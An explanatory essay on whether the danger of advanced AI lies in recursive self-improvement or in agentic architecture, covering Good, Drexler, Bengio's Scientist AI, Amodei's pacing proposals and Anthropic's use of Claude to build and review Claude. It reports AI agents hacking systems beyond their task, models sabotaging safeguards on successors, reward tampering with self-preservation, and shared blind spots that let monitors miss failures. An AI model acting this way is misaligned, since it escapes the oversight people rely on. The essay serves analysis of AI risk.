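# Does the danger of advanced AI lie in self-improvement or in the architecture chosen for it?

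## What self-improvement and architecture mean in this dispute

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. It was a thought experiment for decades, but AI companies now use their own models for much of the coding, and some of the research, that goes into later models. People disagree about whether to limit this practice. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Mark Brakel (2026) demanded immediate limits on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Other researchers place the danger in the architecture, the kind of system that companies build, and expect trouble from it no matter who improves it. Still others think a restriction would itself do harm. "Self-improvement" and "architecture" each have several meanings, so opponents can easily misunderstand each other by using the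 same word in different senses.

### Good's argument

The discussion goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good favored building an ultraintelligent machine, and the essay opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early. Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

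Good's argument shows that a feedback loop could exist, but not how fast it would run. If each generation of machines delivers half the gain of the one before, the total gain can never exceed twice the first. If each generation delivers a larger gain than the last, there is no such limit. Good's premises do not settle which case holds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point in general terms and lists what could slow the process: computing power, energy, data, the time that experiments take, human decisions and diminishing returns.

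Whether an explosion of capability becomes a catastrophe depends on what the machines do with it. Good saw this, and called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make only on the condition that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Docility is a property of the machine and is unrelated to how fast machines improve themselves. Good also discussed both architecture and self-improvement, the two sides of the present dispute. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess what principles later machines would follow when machines designed them.

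### A loop that runs through many hands

The self-improvement loop can extend well beyond one program rewriting itself, the picture that Good's essay easily suggests. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how AI might pass from human-level to far superhuman ability, uses "self" to mean only that the process feeds back into itself, so no single machine has to be what changes. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise describe a loop that runs through people, AI agents (systems that choose and take actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal), automated tests and computers. The loop is recursive because the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

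One turn of such a loop might go like this. A researcher decides that training should cost less. An AI agent proposes a change to the training code and runs the experiment. An evaluator, meaning the test, model or person that judges whether a change is an improvement, scores the result. The change goes into the next training run, and if the resulting model is better at proposing changes, the next turn starts with a more capable agent. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, did part of this, using objectives that people supplied. It combined a language model's proposals with search and automatic scoring to improve algorithms, including some in the infrastructure that AI development relies on.

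*From AGI to ASI* adds two routes to self-improvement besides better code and designs. AI can produce better training data, and many AI systems can divide up work and specialise, as people do.

Many writers define the term more narrowly. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications and use the revised version in the next round. According to *ReSI* (2026), Yampolskiy's definitions in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) count a program as recursive only if each version is better at improving the versions that follow. A program can modify itself, or improve within a fixed algorithm, without meeting that condition. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a stricter definition still. The Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could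 be so terrifying?* quotes it as a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor".

So two people can agree on all the facts about a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is under way there. The broad definition suits this debate better because it covers all the practices that people want to restrict or defend. But it doesn't specify how much of the loop AI runs, which requires separate terms.

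### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who works at OpenAI, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, people direct the work and use a technology to help make better versions of it. For example, Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger iron alloys, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. Ball knows of no historical case of strong recursion. He does not count the human brain, because each generation passes on its knowledge but parents do not design better brains for their children.

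The terms mark the two ends of a range, and most real cases lie somewhere along it because "directing" involves several jobs: choosing the problem, proposing a change, carrying it out, judging the result and approving its use. AI can take over some of these while people keep the rest. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's model research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. That makes Claude more than a raw material, but it still falls short of planning a successor. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds the same mixture across the industry. Several leading companies report that AI generates most of their new code, yet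 no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

The word "disclosed" matters there because outsiders see only what the companies publish, but the open literature suggests the same thing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts them into three groups by who validates an improvement. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal scores the changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In the third, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers fall in the second group.

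The same survey distinguishes between a system that improves against a fixed outside evaluator and one that can also change the standard by which it judges improvement, a difference that the terms "weak" and "strong" recursion blur. If a loop runs unattended against a test that people wrote and the system cannot change, people have still decided what the loop is for. That may no longer be true if the system can rewrite the test. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and computer scientist, says in the Harvard Gazette interview that people may ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better", and that descendants a few generations down could then differ greatly from their ancestors. He adds that this also makes the process hard to start. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, stresses that difficulty, arguing that models have improved most where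 a machine can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, and that progress there does not show that they are gaining the other abilities the loop would need.

A sensible rule for this dispute is that people direct the improvement if they choose its aims, set the standard of success and can in practice refuse a change. Once they can do none of these, AI directs it, even if many people still work on it.

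### Three levels of architecture

In machine learning, "architecture" usually means a network's layers and how they connect. Most current language models use a transformer, a network that processes each piece of a text by weighing its relations to the other pieces. In arguments about safety, the word covers more, and it helps to distinguish three levels: the network, the training objective, and the organisation of the whole system.

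The training objective is what training pushes the network towards. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, explains that companies now combine two objectives. A model first learns to imitate what people write, which is largely a matter of prediction. It then goes through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score. Companies use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the model learns to write out a chain of thought before answering, and on tasks that require acting with software tools. They also use it to strengthen responses that human raters, or models that predict those raters, approve of. The network's basic design can stay the same while the objective changes. According to Bengio, reinforcement learning produces a system that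 selects actions for their effects. He uses "goal-seeking" to describe the system's behaviour and makes no claim about what it experiences.

Organisation concerns what surrounds the trained model and what powers the model has. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that answers one prompt and stops, which is not an agent. The same model becomes an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and a memory, though its weights need not change. Developers can also divide the work among systems. Eric Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services replaces the single general agent with many task-specific services, one of which can develop new services. This allows recursive improvement without any one agent improving itself.

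Much of what people say about "architecture" concerns the objective or the organisation. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) uses an economic model of an AI whose one simple goal is making paperclips, and finds that under certain "architectures" for self-improvement it may hold back from developing the capacity to seize power. "Architectures" there refers to how the improvement is organised. Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues' proposal for an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own and does not act, specifies both an objective and an organisation without ruling out a transformer. According to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement by LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, the training objective rewards the explanatory power of the system's hypotheses and never what its answers bring about in the world.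 The organisation leaves any action the wider system has to take, such as searching or using a tool, to separate, auditable code.

The claim that transformers are not dangerous in themselves therefore does not answer Bengio. His worry would apply equally if a company invented an entirely new network and trained it by reinforcement learning to complete tasks in the world.

The levels can also change at different speeds. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) contrasts a slower loop, which updates the model itself, with a faster one, which updates the prompts, memory and tools around it. Agents can already edit some of these, so the architecture people chose at the start may change later.

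### Three claims that do not stand or fall together

The dispute comes down to three claims:

1. The process is the danger: handing AI development to AI is a main source of catastrophic risk.
2. The architecture is the danger: the main source of risk is that companies build goal-pursuing agents, whoever improves them.
3. Restricting the process is itself a failure: limits on using AI to improve AI would do more harm than good.

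The claims about process and architecture would contradict each other if "the danger" meant the only danger, but few people need that reading. Taken as claims about a main source of risk, neither implies the other. Tools with no goals could improve so fast that nobody has time to assess them before somebody uses them for an attack, in which case the process would be dangerous even without agency. A team could also train a powerful agent over many years, with no help from AI, and lose control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki call recursive improvement a possible "risk amplifier" that is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. That is logically correct, but it doesn't refute the process claim, because limiting recursive improvement may still be the best way to reduce the risk.

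The claim about restriction is different because it concerns what a rule would do. Someone might think the process is very dangerous but still oppose a ban because the least careful developers would ignore it, while someone who thinks the process is harmless might consider a ban pointless. Ball objects specifically to limits on weak recursion because he thinks they would take away tools that safety work depends on. He supports laws that keep people in control of AI development.

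A person can hold two of the claims at once, as Bengio does. His September 2026 essay traces the misbehaviour of AI agents to the principles of their training. Stan reports in *The window for action may close* (2026) that in the same month Bengio was among the scientists who warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement* reports that he called for a ban on fully autonomous self-improvement. These positions are consistent, because if companies are building the wrong sort of system, speeding up its development is also a bad idea.

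### Where the claims part

Two questions sort the cases. Do people or AI direct the improvement? And is the system a goal-pursuing agent?

| | The system is not a goal-pursuing agent | The system is a goal-pursuing agent |
|---|---|---|
| People direct the improvement | Example: researchers use a pure predictor to help design the next one. Process claim: low danger. Architecture claim: low danger. Restriction claim: a ban gives up useful work for little or no safety. | Example: companies use coding agents to help build the next agents. Process claim: danger grows as people hand over more of the direction. Architecture claim: high danger already, if the agents are capable. Restriction claim: a ban removes help with safety research and leaves the agents in place. |
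| AI directs the improvement | Example: automated services develop new services and decide which to build. Process claim: high danger. Architecture claim: low danger while the services stay limited. Restriction claim: a broad ban still does net harm, though Ball's version allows a narrow rule that keeps people in control. | Example: an agent plans and builds its successor. Process claim: very high danger. Architecture claim: high danger, mainly because of the agent. Restriction claim: as for automated services; Ball accepts limits here. |

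The claims about process and architecture predict much the same thing in the top-left and bottom-right cells, so evidence about the other two cells is more useful for separating them. AI companies now work mostly in the top right, with agents that people still direct. Serious misbehaviour there supports the architecture claim, at least if rushed development does not explain it.

The bottom-left cell may be empty. Deciding what to build next, over many steps and by some standard of "better", is close to the definition of an agent, so a set of services that does this might amount to an agent even if no single service is one. Drexler's model depends on engineers being able to build a system that belongs in that cell and stays there. If they can't, handing over the direction of AI development always means handing it to an agent, and in the bottom row the claims about process and architecture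 are about the dangers of the same machine.

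## The case that the improvement process is the danger

Dario Amodei is the best-known person making this case. He is chief executive of Anthropic, which uses its own models to build their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry, including at Anthropic. He thinks it could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI systems, and wants companies to pursue it very carefully, if at all.

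People who think the improvement process is the danger describe three ways it could weaken human control as AI becomes more capable. AI may improve faster than people can test it, a flaw in one generation may shape the next, and people may lose the ability to judge what they approve.

### What the older argument was for

Early writers on AI risk stressed self-improvement mainly to answer people who doubted that AI could far exceed humans, according to *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (Soares and Bensinger, 2022). The post gives the view of Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that was among the first to work on AI risk. Soares recalls that the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected computing to keep growing at its old rate even after AI joined the research. The economist Robin Hanson held that human power lies in shared culture, so a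 superintelligence could not outstrip the rest of humanity. Early writers replied to both that a smart enough AI would improve itself rapidly and leave people far behind. Their argument did not require the first dangerous system to have become dangerous by rewriting itself.

A commenter under the post objects that this oversimplifies, because the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was once called, planned to build a "seed AI", a simple program that could take over the work of improving itself. The commenter is probably right that self-improvement was a plan as well as a debating point, and Soares grants that seed AI was once the top guess of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's leading thinker. But by 2022 Soares had come to think that people might stumble into building a dangerous AI before it did much self-improvement. He added briefly that a self-improving system would be even harder to understand and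 to align, meaning to get it to pursue what its developers intend, and the present case for restricting the process is largely an expansion of that point.

### Improvement outruns testing

Suppose a careful assessment of a new model takes three months. If a company finishes a model every six months, it can assess each one before using it to build the next. If AI help cuts the interval to one month, the company will have built three more models by the time the first assessment ends, each with help from models it had not finished assessing. If the assessment then reveals a problem, the company has to look for it in the three later models too.

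AI companies have used a mild form of self-improvement for years. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. But Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the pace changes as AI takes over more of the work, because AI works much faster than people do.

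How much the speed of improvement matters depends on the new capability. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, start from Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose skill at cyberattack and defence alarmed governments in 2026. They cannot rule out jumps of that size every week or even every day. With software, companies can give defenders early access so that they can patch weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Fist and Khan doubt that early access would work for engineered viruses, because protective equipment and other defences might not be ready in time. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* also raises the possibility that progress accelerates just when alignment techniques that used to work stop working.

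Amodei's own example is the attack of July 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but he argues that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He also argues that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

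Slowing down only helps if people can use the time. Amodei thinks the pause some called for in 2023 would have done little good, because the models of the day could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone very well, so researchers could learn little from them about how later models would go wrong. Today's models do go wrong in ways worth studying. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists what he wants done in that time: tighter monitoring and isolation of models, alignment research, better methods for seeing inside models, and broader tests, because powerful models may evade the existing ones.

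In November he proposed waiting periods during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve future ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he recommended 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 and said it might lengthen the wait. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, shares the fear and finds the offer hopeless. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of a runaway from the capability level that worries him. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days come to between 360 and 540 days, which at least reaches the lower end of the year or two that Amodei asked for in September. So on Häggström's assumption, Amodei's argument supports the wait he recommends and not the one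 his company has adopted. (Even these totals assume that each wait delays the next model by its full length, which it won't if older models carry on with the work.)

AI can speed up testing too, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) shows. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review became the bottleneck, so Claude now also reviews every proposed change. Anthropic ran this automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. By Anthropic's account, its engineers wrote that older code. But Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company merges, and it may not catch its own mistakes as often as it catches other people's.

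### A flaw passes to the next generation

Anthropic describes a future in which the rare misalignment of today's models compounds as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

A model that helps build its successor can pass on its flaws in several ways. It may write some of the training data, design some of the tests and decide which experimental results to trust. A mistaken standard in any of these tasks pushes the successor toward the same mistake, without the model intending it. Fist and Khan also consider sabotage. A model that pursues goals its developers did not intend could use its role in building and overseeing its successor to undermine the safeguards meant to keep the new model within limits.

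Small error rates add up over many generations. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of a system passes on a safety property, such as never deceiving its operators, with probability 0.99. If failures are independent and nothing restores the property once it is lost, it survives 50 generations with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If a check catches nine in ten failures and the company repairs them, the chance of an unrepaired failure falls from 0.01 to 0.001 per generation, and the property survives 50 generations with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.95.

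The improvement from 0.61 to 0.95 depends on the check failing independently of the system. Suppose that half of all failures come from a blind spot that the system and its checker share, perhaps because the same earlier model helped train both. The check then misses all of those failures and still catches nine in ten of the rest.

| Failures the check can see | Unrepaired failures per generation | Chance the property survives 50 generations |
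|---|---|---|
| All of them (the check catches nine in ten) | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| Half of them (the check catches nine in ten of that half) | 0.0055 | 0.76 |
| None, or no check at all | 0.01 | 0.61 |

Adding more checkers of the same kind does not help with the shared half. The bottom row is worse than having no check, because people mistake it for the top row.

Anthropic already uses Claude to judge Claude. In one study, it took 129 moments when a researcher had sent a session off course and asked various Claude models what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's and preferred the best model's 64 per cent of the time. To test for bias, Anthropic repeated the exercise on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. This is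 good evidence that the judge doesn't simply favour Claude, but the test would not expose an error that Claude and the judge both make.

Dependence between generations can also lower the risk. Suppose there is a 0.99 probability that the training method always preserves the property, and that otherwise it fails in the first generation. The first generation is as risky as before, but the chance of the property surviving all 50 is now 0.99. The simple calculation also leaves out repair by the AI. If a later generation restores a lost property one time in ten, then in the long run about 91 per cent of generations have it. Anthropic allows for something like this, suggesting that sufficiently aligned models might find solutions people have missed, or be wise enough to halt development. But a high long-run average offers little protection if one bad generation can do irreversible harm, and a model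 that has lost the property may be poorly suited to restoring it.

### People approve what they cannot judge

All this assumes that somebody can tell what counts as a failure. In October 2026, a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, tried to list the specific conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, was a member of the group and describes the attempt in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). One person assigned to the group declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet over two sessions, with conditions that ranged from fixing cyber vulnerabilities to deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI. Another condition, which Conitzer does not think was a joke, was making sure that the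 AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

The group was sceptical from the start, so the length of its list is weak evidence of danger. The spread is more interesting, and Conitzer attributes it to people picturing different things, beginning with the process itself. Suppose AI does all the work and people only supply hardware and approve each step. They may stop understanding the steps but keep approving them because the AI argues that they are safe. He compares this with a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant high-risk, and asks whether the judge will ever overrule it. If experienced judges defer to a simple system on a familiar question, people will find it very hard to push back when a superhuman AI makes claims about an even more capable one. The comparison is only an intuition, but it shows a weakness in any rule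 that requires nothing more than human approval. People who cannot follow a change have no grounds for refusing it, so they no longer direct the improvement.

The material that people must judge may also become harder to read. Researchers now learn a good deal from a model's chain of thought. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025) warns that they could no longer do so if AI systems came to communicate mainly with one another in machine-optimised code. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* goes further, warning that a system that constantly rewrites its own algorithms could end up with an architecture its operators cannot read at all. Both warnings are speculation about future systems.

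The members of the working group also differed about where the process would lead. Conitzer sees three levels of outcome if it takes off. At the lowest, AI is a much more capable version of what exists now, which breaks into computer systems and proves theorems far more easily but stays mostly in the digital world. At the next, AI acts directly in the physical world, running factories and perhaps building new ones, but still reasons in terms that people can follow. At the highest, it conceives of the world so differently that people could not give it useful feedback even if it asked.

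The right precautions depend on the level. Better cybersecurity is a sensible condition for the lowest level but nearly irrelevant to the highest. Anthropic seems to expect something modest, since it writes that even full recursive self-improvement would not make elections come sooner or reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Conitzer does not see how anyone could argue that the middle level is likely and the highest is not. He wants clarity on this before anyone starts, and he uses game theory to analyze what to do when a rival faces the same choice.

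Many people at AI companies hope to automate alignment research, so that AI can do the work if people can't keep up. Conitzer welcomes AI help but calls full automation a contradiction in terms. If people start the process with an AI researcher in charge of alignment and contribute nothing afterwards, everything the combined system later does about alignment follows from what they built. The system is therefore either aligned or not when they start it, and building the automated researcher is "the last bit of alignment work we do". Conitzer considers one exception, an AI that consults faithful simulations of people. Nobody can build those now, and an unfaithful simulation would rest on a learned model of people, which is the kind of thing the original alignment work had to get right.

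This is a sound argument about full automation, but it doesn't follow that the last piece of work must go badly. Building one trustworthy researcher might be easier than solving every problem it will later face. Anthropic has some evidence that AI can do such research. In April 2026 it published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is close to the problem people would face. The agents were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale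 models. The agents' success at meeting a standard also doesn't settle Conitzer's doubt about whether people know what standard to set.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, favours the middle course, in which people stay in charge and AI helps them monitor other AI. But *Being Against Handoverism* reports that he expects people to lose control quickly on the present path.

### Does the process need a flaw to work on?

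People can misuse a system that has no flaw, since even a tool without goals can improve too fast for defenders to prepare. A sudden, large increase in money and computing power would have the same effect, so recursive self-improvement is special here only because it may be the most likely cause of such rapid improvement.

For loss of control, however, Amodei's swarm argument holds misalignment fixed while increasing capability, and without the misalignment there is no rogue botnet. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Someone who blames the architecture could agree with nearly all of that. Amodei still asks for speed limits because he thinks companies need to slow down enough to make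 those choices safely.

The inherited-error calculation makes a stronger case that the improvement process is itself a danger, because the first generation has the safety property and redesign then removes it. A redesign could also give goals to a system that had none, so starting with a harmless architecture is not enough.

But the 0.99 depends partly on the architecture. Some designs may be much easier than others to copy faithfully and to check. If engineers had a design that kept its safety property with probability 0.99999 per generation, the property would survive 50 generations with probability above 0.999, and the improvement process would add little risk of losing it. Those who see the process as the danger can fairly ask how anyone would confirm such a number once people no longer understand the changes they approve.

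## The case that the architecture is the danger

If engineers had a design that was easy to keep safe from one version to the next, there would be much less reason to worry about inherited flaws. Three researchers have each proposed a kind of AI that they think people could control. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, distrusts the idea of a single general agent and would divide its work among many limited services. Yoshua Bengio distrusts AI systems with goals and would start from one that has none. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, considers language models limited and hard to control, and would replace them with planners that follow objectives written by people.

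### Drexler: recursion without a self-improving machine

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) grew out of documents he circulated between 2016 and 2018. Much writing on AI risk at the time described an opaque, unitary agent that rewrites itself, grows far more intelligent than people and pursues some goal at their expense. Drexler thinks this picture combines two separate things. He expects AI to speed up AI research, but he sees no reason why that should require an agent that acts in the world.

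His argument starts from the premise that if AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate the tasks of AI research, since people do those too. These tasks differ from one another and are loosely connected, and none of them requires an all-round intellect.

The search for a better training algorithm could be divided among several services. One proposes perhaps 500 variations on the method that adjusts a network's weights. Another writes working code for each. A third trains small networks with all of them and measures speed and accuracy, and a fourth selects a few for larger trials. Each service stops once it has delivered its output. Researchers had automated parts of this process by 2017. Drexler cites programs that found better training algorithms and network designs, though only within a range of options that people had defined.

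Engineers then add the winning algorithm to the toolkit they use to train the next version of every system, including the service that proposes candidates. The next round starts with a better proposer, so the technology as a whole improves recursively even though the old proposer never altered itself. The old proposer may not even have been able to learn, since the algorithm that trains a system need not be part of that system.

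This could still be very fast. If the first round takes ten weeks and each later round takes a tenth less time than the one before, any number of rounds will take less than 100 weeks in total. Real experiments have a minimum length, so the rounds are unlikely to keep getting shorter indefinitely, but the total time is the same whether one agent does the work or 400 services do.

Drexler thinks nobody would gain much by building a self-altering agent. A company with services that could do all of AI research could use them to build any system it needed, including an agent for a particular job. A single self-altering agent with the same abilities would be harder to build, because engineers would also have to integrate those abilities tightly and make the system autonomous. The agent would offer customers nothing new. Advanced AI research could therefore produce agents, but it wouldn't depend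 on them. Drexler expects that by the time anyone could build a really dangerous agent, the world will have superhuman security services to contain it.

Drexler uses translation to explain why services should be safer. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, but its task ends when it has produced the translation. Acquiring money or resisting shutdown would only waste computing power, so training for quality and efficiency should push against such behaviour. Even if people can't read the network inside a service, they can restrict it from outside by deciding what information it receives, what it can communicate with and whether anything may change it. Drexler sees the docility that Good wanted from his ultraintelligent machine as largely inherent in a service.

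He goes further and directly contradicts Amodei, arguing that basic AI research could be open-ended, recursive and fast with fairly little human guidance, because the careful supervision belongs at the point where people turn the results into applications. This works if the basic results are neutral building blocks, but less well if they carry flaws. A training method that subtly favours deception, for example, would pass that flaw on to every application built with it, and testers would have to catch it in each one.

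Drexler warns that services could still do harm by empowering bad actors, making dangerous agents easier to build and bringing ordinary AI risks sooner than people expect. He also lists, as a topic for further study, the conditions under which a set of services might start to behave like an agent.

### What companies built instead

Drexler expected broad ability to come from combining many focused systems. AI companies instead trained general models, which use the same weights to translate, write code and answer medical questions. They then turned those models into agents. Fortune (2026) quotes Bengio calling the commercial pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible".

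Part of Drexler's forecast still holds despite this. He thought an agent that keeps transforming itself without limit was pointless, but today's coding agents mostly work with fixed weights, and a separate process at the company trains the next model. Drexler included "stable, task-oriented AI agents" among the things his services would produce. He also defined services by what they do, not by how engineers build them, so a general model that receives one bounded request and answers it still counts as a service.

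He adapted the scheme to language models in a 2023 post, *The Open Agency Model*. General models draft competing plans, other models criticise them, people choose, and systems with limited tasks carry out the chosen plan in steps. The roles don't each need their own specialised network. But if the same model fills all of them, as Claude already does for much of Anthropic's work, the builder and the tester share blind spots, so separating the roles protects people less.

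The bigger problem for Drexler's argument is the incentive to build agents. He thought people would take the safe path because it was also the cheap one, with agents offering "no compelling value". Companies are now spending heavily on agents, presumably because their customers would rather hand over a whole job than assemble 20 services to do it. This doesn't show that services would be unsafe, but it does mean somebody would have to choose them deliberately, perhaps at a cost, and keep choosing them while competitors sell agents.

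### Bengio: the trouble with goals

Dividing the work also helps less if the parts have goals of their own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the main danger to agency, the ability to change the world to achieve goals. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes agency as depending on affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which is a matter of degree. LawZero wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

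Problems with an AI system's goals can arise without self-improvement, even when developers are careful. Developers may state a goal badly, so that the system satisfies the wording but defeats the purpose. They may state it well, and the system may still learn a different goal that produces the right behaviour in training and testing but not in use. Or the system may take control of whatever measures its success. Bengio and colleagues cite a theoretical result that tampering with the reward, combined with self-preservation, is the best strategy for maximising reward wherever it is feasible. A system can also achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources.

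Scientist AI, the alternative that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Neither part relies on a single theory. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that the system can return several possible answers, each with a probability.

For a question about harm, the calculation is:

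P(harm | action, data) = the sum, over all theories, of P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

The system estimates how likely harm would be if each theory were true, and weights each estimate by how well the evidence supports that theory.

An AI agent might propose to switch off an old server. One theory, with a probability of 0.7, is that nobody uses the server any more, in which case the chance of harm is 1 per cent. The other, with a probability of 0.3, is that a hospital still keeps records on it, in which case the chance is 50 per cent. The weighted chance of harm is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 15.7 per cent. A system that adopted only the likelier theory would estimate it at 1 per cent, which is badly overconfident.

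### Checking an agent's action

Bengio hopes to make a system without goals useful in a world full of agents by having it predict the harm an action would cause before it happens. That prediction is enough to stop a bad action without a second agent.

In the version described in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues' *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), ordinary code around the system, called the scaffold, queries the system for the probability of a listed harm with and without the action. The scaffold blocks the action if the odds of harm with it exceed the odds without it by more than a set threshold. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

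Suppose that leaving the old server on carries a 0.5 per cent risk of harm, because it might fail anyway. The system that considers both theories puts the risk of switching it off at 15.7 per cent, which raises the odds of harm about 37-fold. The overconfident system puts it at 1 per cent, which raises them only about twofold. If the threshold for blocking an action is a tenfold increase, only the first system blocks the switch-off.

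The same check can apply to the system's own answers. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The system puts the chance at 55 per cent. It then estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to a harm the designers had listed, and the scaffold withholds the answer.

The approach works only if the estimates are honest, and Bengio doesn't trust current language models to give honest ones, because they were trained to imitate people and then to produce answers people approve of. The 2026 design changes the training in two ways.

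One change is that the developers mark each statement in the data either as a fact, such as a measurement or a mathematical proof, or as a record that somebody said something. If people claim on thousands of web pages that the Earth is flat, the system has to explain why they wrote that, and the best explanation is that they were wrong. An ordinary language model learns to continue such a page with similar claims. The marking is also meant to stop the system from adopting the ambitions and deceptions it reads about, because the system treats them as evidence about the writers.

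The other change is to what training rewards. Bengio and colleagues require "consequence-invariance", which means that nothing in training may depend on what the system's answers bring about once people use them. LawZero illustrates the problem with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make it true. Training only on a fixed set of past data removes the reward for making predictions come true in this way. The requirement also bars developers from choosing between versions of the system by checking which one's forecasts came true after release, because that would favour versions that steer events. The system can still predict the effects of its own answers if asked.

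### What LawZero has shown

The 2026 paper contains a mathematical argument that training under these rules is unlikely to yield a dangerous system. Its central result is an inequality:

probability of a dangerous system ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group the possible systems by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group before training favors some systems over others, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous system would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the upper limit would be 1, which rules nothing out.

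The case for a small R is that serious harm takes coordination. To help an attacker past the guardrail, a system would have to understate the danger repeatedly, in ways that fit together. If twenty independent mistakes each have a 1 per cent chance, the probability that they all occur is 10⁻⁴⁰. The case for a small C is that training never rewards the consequences of the answers, so it does not directly favour the rare systems whose mistakes line up.

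If the mistakes share a cause, such as a blind spot about biology, the relevant figure is closer to 1 per cent. C must cover any accident of training that makes mistakes coincide in this way. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to think C is small, but estimating it would require measurements from a real system.

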